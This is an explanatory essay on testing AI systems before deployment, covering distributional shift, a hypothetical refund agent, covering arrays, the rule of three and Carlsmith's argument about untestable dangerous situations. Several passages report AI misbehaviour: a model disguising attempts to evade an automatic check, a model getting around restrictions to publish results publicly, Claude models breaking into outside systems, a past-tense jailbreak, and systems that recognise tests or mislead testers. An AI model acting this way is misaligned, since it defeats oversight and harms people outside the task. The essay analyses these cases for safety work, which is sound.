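# Testing AI systems across varied contexts before deployment

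## What changes when a system leaves the laboratory

Before releasing an AI system, developers test it in situations they choose and use the results to find faults, compare versions and decide whether it is ready for the public. The public then uses it in other situations, where the test results may not hold. Whether they do is an old question in statistics, and machine learning makes it harder to answer. A modern AI system's behaviour comes from patterns in its training data, so nobody can find out what it will do with an unfamiliar case by reading its code.

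### Training, testing and deployment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes how developers build a general-purpose AI system in stages. They first gather and clean data. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through a model and adjust its internal numbers. In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses, alternating between further training and tests until it meets their specification. They then combine the model with other components, such as a chat interface, content filters and web access, to form a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around models such as GPT-5. Testing the model alone therefore leaves the rest of the system untested.

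Deployment is the real use of a system by people or institutions, including staff at the company that built it. A first deployment is the first such use of a new system or version. A test environment is any setting that a developer or outside evaluator builds or chooses in order to observe the system before its first deployment.

In the simplest kind of test, developers set aside part of their data, train on the rest, and count the errors on the part they set aside. That count predicts future errors if future cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of situation turns up about as often as it did in the data. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, treats this as the field's default assumption. In its example, a company trains a cat door's detector on pictures of cats and dogs, installs the door in a customer's home and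 never updates it.

Distributional shift is a difference between the distribution of data on which developers trained or tested a system and the distribution it meets in use. In one textbook example, a start-up wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took blood from university students instead. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. Testing it on held-out samples would not have exposed the problem, because those samples would have had the same defect.

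### Three forms of shift

In this section, p is the distribution in training or testing, q is the distribution in deployment, x is an input and y is the correct answer. Then p(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct answer when the input is x.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same: q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x). For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs might be given cartoons instead. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but it looks very different from the photographs in the training set.

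In label shift, some answers become more or less common, but the cases with a given answer look the same as before (q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y)). Influenza produces the same symptoms in January as in July, but far more of the people in the waiting room have it in January.

Under concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes, so q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x) while q(x) = p(x). Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the right translation of a word depends on where the speaker lives. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting newspaper articles, where the same article is local news in one city and world news in another.

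The first two are easy to confuse because more influenza in the waiting room also means more coughing, so the inputs change along with the answers. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, the choice between the two labels mostly depends on whether one takes the input to cause the answer or the answer to cause the input. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds sub-population shift, in which the same groups are present in different proportions. Real deployments can mix all of these. If a shift could take any form, no method could cope with it. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of every cat becoming a dog overnight while the pictures stay the same, a change that no amount of unlabelled pictures would reveal.

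### A refund agent and its customers

An imaginary online shop wants an AI agent, a language model with access to tools, to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's policy, and either issues or declines the refund. Its developers test it on 500 scripted tickets, each with a known correct outcome, and it gets 476 right, or 95.2%. The shop then lets customers use it.

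All three forms of shift can follow. Customers write differently from the scriptwriters (covariate shift). A faulty batch of kettles raises the share of valid claims (label shift). The shop shortens its return window from 30 days to 14, and a message that used to earn a refund no longer does (concept shift). But these formulas leave out a lot because they describe a system that receives an input and returns an answer. An agent acts in a context, which is the full set of circumstances around it, including inputs, users, tools, permissions, task length and stakes. Across the 500 tickets, the inputs vary but nearly everything else stays fixed.

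Inputs vary less in testing than they will after deployment. Real customer messages can include a photograph of a torn box, a courier's email pasted in the middle, a single complaint about two orders, or the wrong order number.

Users also behave differently outside the laboratory. Many developers test customer-service agents with a second language model playing the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced that model with 451 people on 165 retail and airline tasks, keeping the agent the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers were easier to serve because they gave their details at the start and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its turns were polite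 and 1% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29% for the human participants.

Simulated tests can underestimate an agent as well as overestimate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 retail tasks to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with the 2024 model GPT-4o as the agent. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had failed all five simulated attempts, it succeeded 30.8% of the time. Selection partly explains the second result, since a task chosen for a score of zero can only match or beat that score, but the drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way.

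An average over users can also hide large differences between them. Seshadri and colleagues found a success rate of 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 people in that age group were speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. The refund shop's success rate therefore depends partly on who its customers are, and the scripted tickets contain no information about that.

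Interactions can also last longer outside the laboratory. A scripted ticket ends after a few exchanges, but a real customer may return after three days, quote a promise from the first conversation and add a second complaint. The agent has to keep its account of the case straight. Bengio and colleagues reported that agents available in 2025 often lost track of their progress as tasks grew longer.

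The refund tool writes to a dummy database in the test, but in the shop it moves money and opens customer records. Suppose the payment service issues a refund and then times out before confirming it. An agent that tries again will issue the refund twice. The test tickets can't expose this fault because it arises between the agent and the real tool, which the test environment replaced with something simpler.

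Some of the customers a deployed system serves may be other AI systems. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents acting for the company's employees posted goods, made offers and closed sales with one another, without human intervention once trading began. An AI agent that handles refunds could meet a similar assistant, which could repeat a request indefinitely in slightly different words.

Some users will try to cheat the system. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. According to a follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), the shop lost money, and mischievous employees goaded the model into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. The employees were amusing themselves, but people who stand to gain from a refund have a stronger reason to look for wording that gets them one, and they will reuse it once they find it.

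The stakes also change, since a wrong answer in the shop costs the owner or the customer money, not just a mark on a test. Stakes affect how people behave, which limits even the human study. Zhou and colleagues' participants were playing a role and had no purchase of their own to lose, so 63.6% is still a result from a test environment. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

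Conditions also change after a system is deployed. *Dive into Deep Learning* mentions a recommendation system that works all winter but keeps suggesting Santa hats long after Christmas. The refund agent will have to handle products, couriers and consumer rules that did not exist when its developers wrote the tickets.

Finally, the agent's decisions change the messages customers send it. The textbook's example is a lender who notices that borrowers in Oxford shoes repay more often than borrowers in trainers, and starts lending on that basis. Applicants find out and all start wearing Oxfords, so the shoes no longer predict repayment. Similarly, if the refund agent is generous to anyone who mentions a broken seal, claims of broken seals will become common. A larger set of scripted tickets would not have captured this, because those customers had no reason to write such messages until the agent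 began granting refunds for them.

### The shift as a safety problem

Statisticians had studied changing distributions for years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presented them as a safety problem. The paper listed robustness to distributional shift among five research problems about accidents in machine learning, and illustrated it with an imaginary cleaning robot. Harsh chemicals that worked well on factory floors could do damage in an office, and a robot that had never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap.

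The main concern about distributional shift in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is that a system will make errors without signalling them. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and often reports high confidence in its mistakes, which some of the paper's authors had seen in their own work. Such confidence can stop a wrong medical diagnosis from ever reaching a human reviewer. The paper therefore argues that a system facing a new distribution should often perform well, and should also recognise when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask for help. A refund agent that recognised this would pass unusual cases to a member of staff instead of paying or refusing them as confidently as ordinary ones.

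Ten years later, Bengio and colleagues describe the same difficulty in general-purpose AI as an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. One reason they give is that some benchmarks, or standard tests, do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. For example, a model can use a shortcut to reach the right option in a multiple-choice question. Tests can also miss changes that matter to users. In one study they cite, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot anticipate everything users might try. Putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough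 to get around some models' safety training.

Part of this gap comes from how tests are scored, and would remain even if a test contained exactly the right situations. The automatic check in the customer-service benchmark compares the final state of a database with the expected one. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successes, and 33% of those that passed it as failures or only partial successes.

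### When a shift does no harm

A change in distribution does not always change performance. If the agent's failure rate on each kind of ticket stays fixed, its overall rate is the average of those rates, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose 450 of the 500 scripted tickets were routine and 50 were disputes, and the agent failed on 2% of the routine tickets and 30% of the disputes. That makes 9 + 15 = 24 failures, or 4.8% overall. If disputes make up 40% of real traffic, the overall rate rises to 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30% = 13.2%, although the agent has not changed. If it had failed on 4.8% of both kinds, the new mix would not have affected the overall rate.

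A developer who knows the deployment mix can use the same calculation to partly correct the test results, weighting each case by the ratio q(x)/p(x). The method fails for situations that occur in deployment but never occurred in the test, because p(x) is zero. Amodei and colleagues add that the estimate becomes very unstable unless the two distributions are close. The method also assumes covariate shift, which nobody can check without correct answers for deployment cases.

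Whether a system's failure rate stays low on a new kind of case depends on which features of its inputs the system relies on. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a video-game engine. The engine drew every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector learned to recognize that texture. It did well on other images from the engine but failed badly in a real car. A detector that relied on the shape of the road's edge might have kept working there. Amodei and colleagues describe a mathematical counterpart, in which the true relationship between inputs and output is a straight line plus noise that averages zero at every input. The same line then gives the best predictions however the inputs are distributed.

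An influx of customers from a new city should not cause problems for the refund agent if it bases its decisions on the purchase date and the condition of the goods. But if the scriptwriters made honest customers courteous and fraudsters curt, and the developers tuned the agent on similar scripts, it could score well by treating curtness as a sign of fraud. Real customers are often curt, so the agent would turn away honest people, and the developers could not have foreseen this from the 95.2% score. Developers usually do not know whether their agent relies on the facts of the purchase or on the customer's tone.

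They can limit the damage by restricting the system to an operating domain, the set of places, conditions and tasks for which it is approved. The idea is well established in automated driving, where the domain covers geography, weather, roads and traffic. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the domain is part of any claim about performance, and that extending the claim beyond that domain requires further evidence. The shop might approve its agent for undisputed claims under £50, in English, within the return window, and send everything else to staff. That would remove most of the disputes from the example above, but it would do much less to stop a customer who has learned to split a £400 dispute into ten £40 claims.

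## How many situations there are and how few a test covers

Suppose the refund agent's developers decide to vary the whole context instead of only the customer's request. They list twelve factors, including the product, the reason for the claim, the customer's language, the payment method and the length of the conversation, and allow five values for each. That gives 5¹² = 244,140,625 situations. At one test a second, the developers would need nearly eight years to try them all. Their 500 tickets, even if no two were alike, would cover about two in every million situations. A thirteenth factor with five values would multiply the total by five.

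### Covering pairs instead of whole situations

Engineers who test ordinary software have the same problem and a partial solution to it. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) argued in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that most faults need only a few conditions to coincide. They imagine a microwave oven that fails when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes. The oven's other settings make no difference, so any test that includes those two values will expose the fault.

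The evidence comes from a comparison of 329 bug reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data with earlier studies. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that a single value triggered 67% of the NASA failures and that tests of every pair of values would have caught 93%. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have caught 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions to trigger it. No failure in the early Mozilla browser or the Apache web server needed more than six.

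If faults are like this, testers can settle for a set of tests in which every pair of values turns up somewhere. One ticket with twelve factors already contains 66 pairs. The name for such a set is a covering array, and a small one for the refund agent might look like this:

| Ticket | Photo attached | Box opened | Paid by gift card | Second complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
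| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

The five tickets include all four combinations of yes and no for any two columns, as the full set of sixteen does. NIST notes that no smaller set would include them all.

With twelve factors of five values each, the developers need at least 25 tickets, because any two factors have 25 combinations of values and each ticket covers only one of them. In *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, Colbourn (2004) constructed 45 tests that cover every pair of values across 35 such factors. Dropping 23 of the factors leaves a valid set for twelve, so the smallest set that covers every pair has between 25 and 45 tickets, out of 244 million possible situations.

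For n factors with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of t values grows roughly as vᵗ log n. Adding factors therefore requires few extra tests, but raising t requires many. The refund agent would need at least 625 tickets for all combinations of four values and at least 15,625 for all combinations of six. In the NIST guide's smartphone example, which has 172,800 possible configurations, 29 tests cover all pairs and 9,168 cover all combinations of six. According to the guide, testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more. NIST's *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?* recommends testing combinations of four to six for strong assurance, while acknowledging that nothing guarantees finding every defect.

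Even for ordinary software, the method depends on certain conditions. Testers must divide continuous quantities, such as a price, into a few classes and assume that the system treats every value in a class the same way. They must also know the correct output for every test. Kuhn and colleagues add that the method may work less well where failures depend on a sequence of events, and a refund conversation is such a sequence. They also mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose software failed because the rocket's horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's. That one factor was enough to cause the failure, but a covering array built from Ariane 4's velocities would not have included the higher velocity.

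### Whether learned systems fail in the same way

A programmer might write an instruction that runs only if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. If the instruction is wrong, the fault appears only when both conditions are met. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* points out that a neural network has no written decisions like this, and that its behaviour depends on connections formed from large volumes of data. A network adds up many small influences, and its answer can change when the total crosses a threshold.

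Suppose the refund agent wrongly treats a claim as fraud whenever at least nine of the twelve factors take a slightly suspicious value. Of the 244 million situations, 15,185 trigger this fault, or about one in 16,000. Six suspicious values are not enough to trigger it, so a covering array for pairs, or even for sixes, could miss it.

It is not yet known how common such faults are in learned systems, but NIST expects its method to work for these systems too. It cites a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. It also cites a 2023 experiment on automated driving in which testing three-way combinations exposed every type of fault, while random tests sometimes missed some. NIST concludes that covering combinations of five to seven inputs can give high assurance. But investigators identified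 the four factors after the crash, and a tester would have had to include the truck's height and angle in the list of inputs beforehand. According to Dola and colleagues, the underlying difficulty is that traditional methods use a specification of the inputs to divide them into classes, and deep neural networks have no such specification.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) offers some support for NIST's view. The researchers disturbed the inputs of image and language classifiers, for example by blurring or brightening a picture. If two disturbances acted independently, their effects would multiply, so a model with 90% accuracy under one and 80% under the other would have 72% under both. Disturbances often interact, so the team trained a second model on test results for one or two disturbances to predict accuracy under three or four. Across five tasks, the error in the predicted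 average was below 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer runs. Tests of simple combinations therefore provide a lot of information about average accuracy, but predictions with errors of several per cent are far too coarse to detect a fault that affects one situation in 16,000.

### The rule of three

Covering arrays give no estimate of how often a system will fail. For that, suppose the developers run n independent trials, each with the same probability p of failure, and see no failures at all. One trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

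(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three.

Even if the refund agent had passed all 500 tickets, its failure rate could have been as high as 3/500, or 0.6%. At 100,000 requests a month, that would be 600 mistakes. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this calculation to surgeons, who may take a run of operations without a disaster as proof that the procedure is safe. After 30 such operations, the risk could still be about one in ten.

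Under this rule, testing for rare and serious failures requires enormous samples. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

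A car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of completing them without one. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance. If one death occurred, the car would have to drive about 435 million miles to give the same assurance as 275 million without a death. Kalra and Paddock estimated that testing would require hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, and concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence. Waymo's large driverless mileage does not change that conclusion, because the company accumulated it after release, while carrying the public.

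Some statisticians object to estimating a failure rate from a clean record alone. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian calculation, which combines the trials with a prior, a statement of what one believed beforehand. It argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative", because a deliberately cautious upper limit can lead to bad decisions when people use it in later calculations. The choice of prior affects the result. After 500 clean tickets, two common priors that supposedly express ignorance give average failure rates of 0.2% and 0.1%. A developer with records from earlier versions of the agent could choose a better prior than either, provided the new version resembles the old ones, but nobody has such records for a new kind of system.

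### More contexts or more repetitions

The rule of three applies to independent trials, but test runs are often not independent. If the refund agent misreads one courier's tracking page, it may fail on every ticket that involves that courier. Running those tickets 500 times would mostly repeat the same mistake, and 500 clean runs with a different courier would not detect it.

Survey statisticians have a correction for this, because households on one street resemble each other more than households across a country do. Let m be the number of runs in each context and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same context. If ρ is 0, two runs in one context are no more alike than runs in different contexts. If ρ is 1, all the runs in a context succeed or fail together. When each run has variance σ², the total for m runs has variance mσ² from the runs themselves and a further m(m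 − 1)ρσ² from the correlations between them. Together these come to mσ² multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

This factor is the design effect. Dividing the total number of runs by it gives the number of independent trials that would estimate the average failure rate equally well. With ρ = 0.2, the results are:

| Contexts | Runs in each | Total runs | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
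| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 100.8 | 99 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 1,000.8 | 100 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 10.8 | 926 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 1.8 | 5,556 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

Running the test ten times as often in the same 20 contexts adds almost no information. The equivalent number of trials cannot exceed the number of contexts divided by ρ, which is 100 here, however often the developers repeat the test. As a rough guide, a test with no failures would put an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3% with 20 contexts and about 0.03% with 10,000.

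The result depends heavily on ρ, and 0.2 is only an assumption. If ρ were 0.01, then 500 runs in each of 20 contexts would be equivalent to about 1,670 trials. Developers can estimate ρ by running several trials in each of many contexts, but an estimate from only 20 contexts will be poor. Developers also need some repeated trials within a context because language models choose their words partly at random, so a single failure does not show whether the agent always fails there or fails once in fifty attempts.

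Contexts that look separate can also share a hidden cause of failure. If one language model plays the customer in all 10,000 contexts, every trial depends on that model's behavior, such as the unusual politeness that Zhou and colleagues measured in GPT-4o. The number of independent trials could then be far below 10,000.

### Situations that are missing from the list

Customers will also bring situations that the developers never listed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate how often this will happen. If you sort a sample of n situations from real use into types, and n₁ of those types occur exactly once, the probability that the next situation will be of a new type is about n₁/n.

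If we remove one situation from the sample, its type will be missing from the rest only if that type occurred exactly once. Doing this for each of the n situations in turn therefore gives a missing type n₁ times, where n₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once. The next customer's message relates to the whole sample in much the same way as each removed message did to the rest, so n₁/n is a reasonable estimate of the chance that its type is new.

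Suppose the refund shop sorts 10,000 real messages and finds 300 types that occur only once. Then about 3% of future messages will be of types not in the sample. If the developers write a test for every type they found, their coverage (the share of situations in deployment that resemble something in the test) will be about 97%. At 50,000 messages a month, about 1,500 will still be of types they haven't tested.

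The estimate needs a sample of real use, so it doesn't work on scripted tickets. If a scriptwriter wrote two tickets of every type, no type would occur only once, and the formula would give a 0% chance of anything new. The estimate also depends on how finely the shop sorts its messages. If "damaged kettle" and "damaged toaster" count as different types, more types will occur only once. The formula also doesn't predict what the new situations will be or how much harm a mistake in them would do.

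### Failures too rare for the sample

A tail failure, one so rare that an ordinary test will probably miss it, can also occur in a familiar type of conversation. Suppose a fault appears once in every 10 million conversations and the developers test one million. The probability of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

Testers would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs about once in 10 million. In a service that handles 10 million conversations a day, that fault would occur about once a day. The same arithmetic limits any forecast based on a sample of past conversations, such as OpenAI's deployment simulation.

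A system may have many such faults. If it had 1,000, each appearing in one in 10 million conversations, roughly one conversation in 10,000 would go wrong. A test of a million conversations would reveal about 95 of the faults. After the developers fixed those, the remaining 905 would still affect about one conversation in 11,000, so the failure rate would hardly change.

Rare faults matter most when they are expensive. Suppose the refund agent overpays by £5 in one conversation in a hundred and exposes the customer database, at a cost of £5 million, in one in 10 million. On average, the overpayments cost 5p per conversation and the exposures cost 50p. A test of a million conversations would measure the overpayments precisely but would probably contain no exposures.

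Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, criticise the usual accuracy score for this reason. The score gives every example and every error the same weight, so a system with 99% accuracy can have severe faults in the remaining 1%. They note that mistaking a cat for a dog counts the same as mistaking a person for an animal, and that a test of a stop-sign detector would normally ignore whether pedestrians are present. They recommend that developers deliberately design tests for dangerous cases, as software engineers do. For the refund agent, that would mean trying to make it expose the database instead of waiting for it to do so by chance. Such a search can find a rare failure in far fewer runs, but it cannot measure how often the failure will occur in use.

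### Error in a new domain

In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a mathematical limit on how badly a classifier can do when it moves from one distribution to another. With p for the test distribution, q for deployment and h for the system, it reads:

error in q ≤ error in p + D + λ.

The error in p is the ordinary test result, 4.8% for the refund agent. The developers can measure it.

D measures the distance between the two distributions. Any two models of the same general kind as h disagree at some rate in testing and at some rate in deployment, and D is the largest difference between those rates that any such pair can produce. It depends only on inputs, so developers can estimate it without knowing any correct answers. A common shortcut is to train another classifier to tell test messages from real ones. The better it does, the further apart the distributions are. But this requires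 real messages, which developers don't have before a first deployment.

Finally, λ is the smallest combined error, in testing plus deployment, that any single model of that kind could achieve. It is large when no single model can do well in both. Calculating λ requires correct answers for deployment inputs, so test data alone is not enough.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the model with the smallest combined error, and suppose there are only two possible answers, such as refund or no refund.

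1. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. Their rate of disagreement in deployment is at most their rate in testing plus D, by the definition of D.
3. Where they disagree in testing, one of them must be wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their test errors.

Adding these up gives the test error of h, plus D, plus the two errors of h*, which together are λ.

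The shop's change of policy shows that λ can be large even when D is zero. Suppose 20% of claims arrive between 15 and 30 days after purchase. When the return window shrinks from 30 days to 14, customers send the same messages as before, so D is zero. But the correct answer to each of those claims changes, so any fixed rule must get them wrong either before or after the change, and λ is at least 20%. If some rule could handle everything else perfectly, λ would be exactly 20% and the limit would be 4.8% + 0 + 20% = 24.8%. If the agent kept applying the old policy, its actual error would be between 15.2% and 24.8%. Neither the old test nor unlabelled new messages would reveal the problem.

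Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make the general point that when two accounts of the world fit the available observations equally well, more observations of the same kind cannot show which is true. Deciding between them takes a different kind of evidence, which for the shop could be as simple as reading the new policy.

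For a large neural network, the formula is usually too loose to give a useful number. Such networks are so flexible that some pair of them will agree on nearly all test inputs and disagree on nearly all deployment inputs. D is then close to 1, and the limit on the error is close to or above 100%.

### Where the test situations come from

Most of these calculations assume that the tested contexts are a random sample of the ones that matter. The rule of three gives a failure rate only for the population the trials came from, and 10,000 scripted contexts come from the situations their writers thought of. Lin and colleagues add that a failure count means little without a measure of exposure, or how many opportunities the system had to fail. In a rate such as "one in 10 million conversations", a single question about opening hours and a dispute with 200 tool calls count as equal opportunities.

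A driverless car in one city has a reasonable population of situations to sample from, because people already drive there and public records contain their mileage and crashes. That population is much harder to define for a general-purpose assistant, because people invent uses after release and what they ask for depends on what the new version can do. A wording that makes the assistant fail may occur once in 10 million ordinary conversations, then become common within a day of someone posting it online. The objection is that, however large the test, there is too little evidence for any distribution over such open-ended use to support a precise failure rate.

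I think this objection is right about precise failure rates for open-ended systems, though some weaker claims survive it.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that combinatorial coverage uses set theory to measure the proportion of valid combinations of factor values that appear in a test. This measure requires no probabilities, but it does depend on a complete list of factors and their values.

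Developers can also report results for each kind of situation separately. The refund agent failed on 2% of routine tickets and 30% of disputes, so if those rates hold in deployment, its overall failure rate will be between 2% and 30% for any mix of the two. A shop that cannot predict the mix can plan for 30%, or keep disputes away from the agent. But the range covers only the two kinds of ticket the developers thought to test, and a third kind could have a failure rate above 30%.

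## Why a first release is a poor place to find failures

The refund shop's developers might test the agent briefly, release it and fix whatever goes wrong. A week of real messages would include requests that the scriptwriters had not thought of, in the proportions that customers actually send them. Whether that is reasonable depends on how far a mistake spreads, how soon someone notices it, who bears the harm and whether anyone can undo it.

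### When customers find the failures

A single model can make the same mistake everywhere at once. Suppose a shop with 200 human clerks changes its returns policy, and each clerk independently has a 1% chance of misreading the new rule. About two of them will get it wrong, and their colleagues will probably notice. Now suppose one model does all the work and also has a 1% chance of misreading the rule. The expected number of wrong decisions is the same, but there is a 1% chance that the model applies the rule incorrectly everywhere. If it does misread the rule, a second copy used as a checker will probably misread it too. One advantage of sharing a model is that a correction reaches every copy at once.

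Many failures also go unnoticed. When the agent wrongly refuses an honest customer, it sends a polite message that looks just like a correct refusal, and some customers will give up. Customers who receive too much money have even less reason to complain. The shop might find out months later, when an accountant compares the refunds with the returned goods.

Long tasks make unnoticed failures more likely because each step can look acceptable on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automatic check blocked it, the model disguised its next attempt to avoid detection. The model openly explained what it was doing, so anyone who read the whole record would have understood, but the check examined only single actions.

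The people harmed by these mistakes did not agree to test the shop's software. A customer who wants £30 back for a kettle has not been told about an experiment and given the chance to refuse, as volunteers in a clinical trial are. The shop therefore has a reason to test the software with willing participants first, and to compensate other customers for the mistakes that reach them. It can still release an imperfect product, since every product has undiscovered faults and delay also harms customers.

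Finally, some harms are permanent. The shop can repay a customer whom it wrongly refused, but it can't recall a customer list that strangers have copied. OpenAI gives a harmless example from an internal evaluation, in which a model found a better way to train a small language model for a public competition. Its instructions were to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it got around its restrictions and published them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other competitors had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same competition, also found the method and used it. If the model had published medical records, withdrawing them would not have undone the leak either.

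That leak came from a test, so a system's failures can have effects outside the laboratory even when the system is kept inside it. In a more serious case, which Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

These four problems do not always occur together. A misspelt greeting might reach a million people who never agreed to be test subjects and still do no harm. The case against learning from a first release is much stronger for a failure that is widespread, hard to notice and permanent.

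### Safety that nobody can test directly

In an August 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the extreme case, which he called "generalization without room for mistakes". He is concerned with AI systems that could take control away from humanity if they tried. A "dangerous input" is any situation that gives such a system a real chance of taking control, and any other situation is a "safe input".

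1. At some point people will put AI systems in dangerous situations and rely on them not to take the catastrophic option.
2. Nobody can safely test whether a system will refuse that option, because failing the test would be the catastrophe.
3. Developers must therefore infer how the system will behave from situations in which bad behaviour does little harm.
4. Those situations differ from the dangerous ones in at least one respect, the danger itself, and the system may respond to that difference.

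By design, the test includes no dangerous situations. Neither weighting the results nor applying the rule of three can make up for this, because both need trials from those situations.

Many people reject the first step. In a talk the following month, Carlsmith acknowledged this and asked the audience to consider separately how frightening the situation would be if the step were true.

Carlsmith thinks success is possible even with only one try. You can trust a close friend with a gun even if the friend has never had the chance to shoot you, because you have watched the friend for years, know how people generally behave and know the friend wants to stay out of prison. Engineers also landed people on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising on enough similar problems. Developers can put an AI system through a vast number of situations at computer speed, which you can't do with a friend.

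The system needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every one that anyone can imagine. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, compares this with image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for everyday use even though a specially altered picture would fool them. Restricting a system's operating domain therefore makes the problem smaller, because an agent that is never given the power to do something catastrophic does not have to be trusted with it.

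The essay of August 2025 also describes how developers might gain confidence about untested situations. For example, an AI might have a button that gives it more computing power. Pressing it would help with almost any task, but the developers have trained the AI not to. The AI has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To predict whether it would press the button when it met one, the developers can keep fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, then check whether the AI leaves the button alone when it meets them. If it does, it will probably behave the same way with Dolphins fans.

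This is the reason to test on a held-out context, a whole kind of situation that developers keep out of training. It works here because supporting the Dolphins instead of the Jets has nothing to do with the button. But real power might strongly affect whether an AI seeks power, so the jump from safe to dangerous situations could be unlike any that developers have been able to study.

Carlsmith lists five things that make the jump harder. Testers may be unable to judge whether complicated behaviour is good. They may recognise good behaviour but fail to produce it. They may be unable to test some harmless situations, such as tasks that take many months. They may not understand the system's internal reasoning. And the system may be trying to mislead them, a problem nuclear engineers do not have. Testers could stage a fake opportunity and see whether the system takes it, but Carlsmith does not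 count on this working with a system clever enough to recognise the fake.

Carlsmith also recommends against making a system more capable and giving it dangerous options at the same time. The more capable system should first be studied in confinement. The refund shop could likewise avoid installing a new model and raising its refund limit in the same week. If something then went wrong, the staff would have a better idea why.

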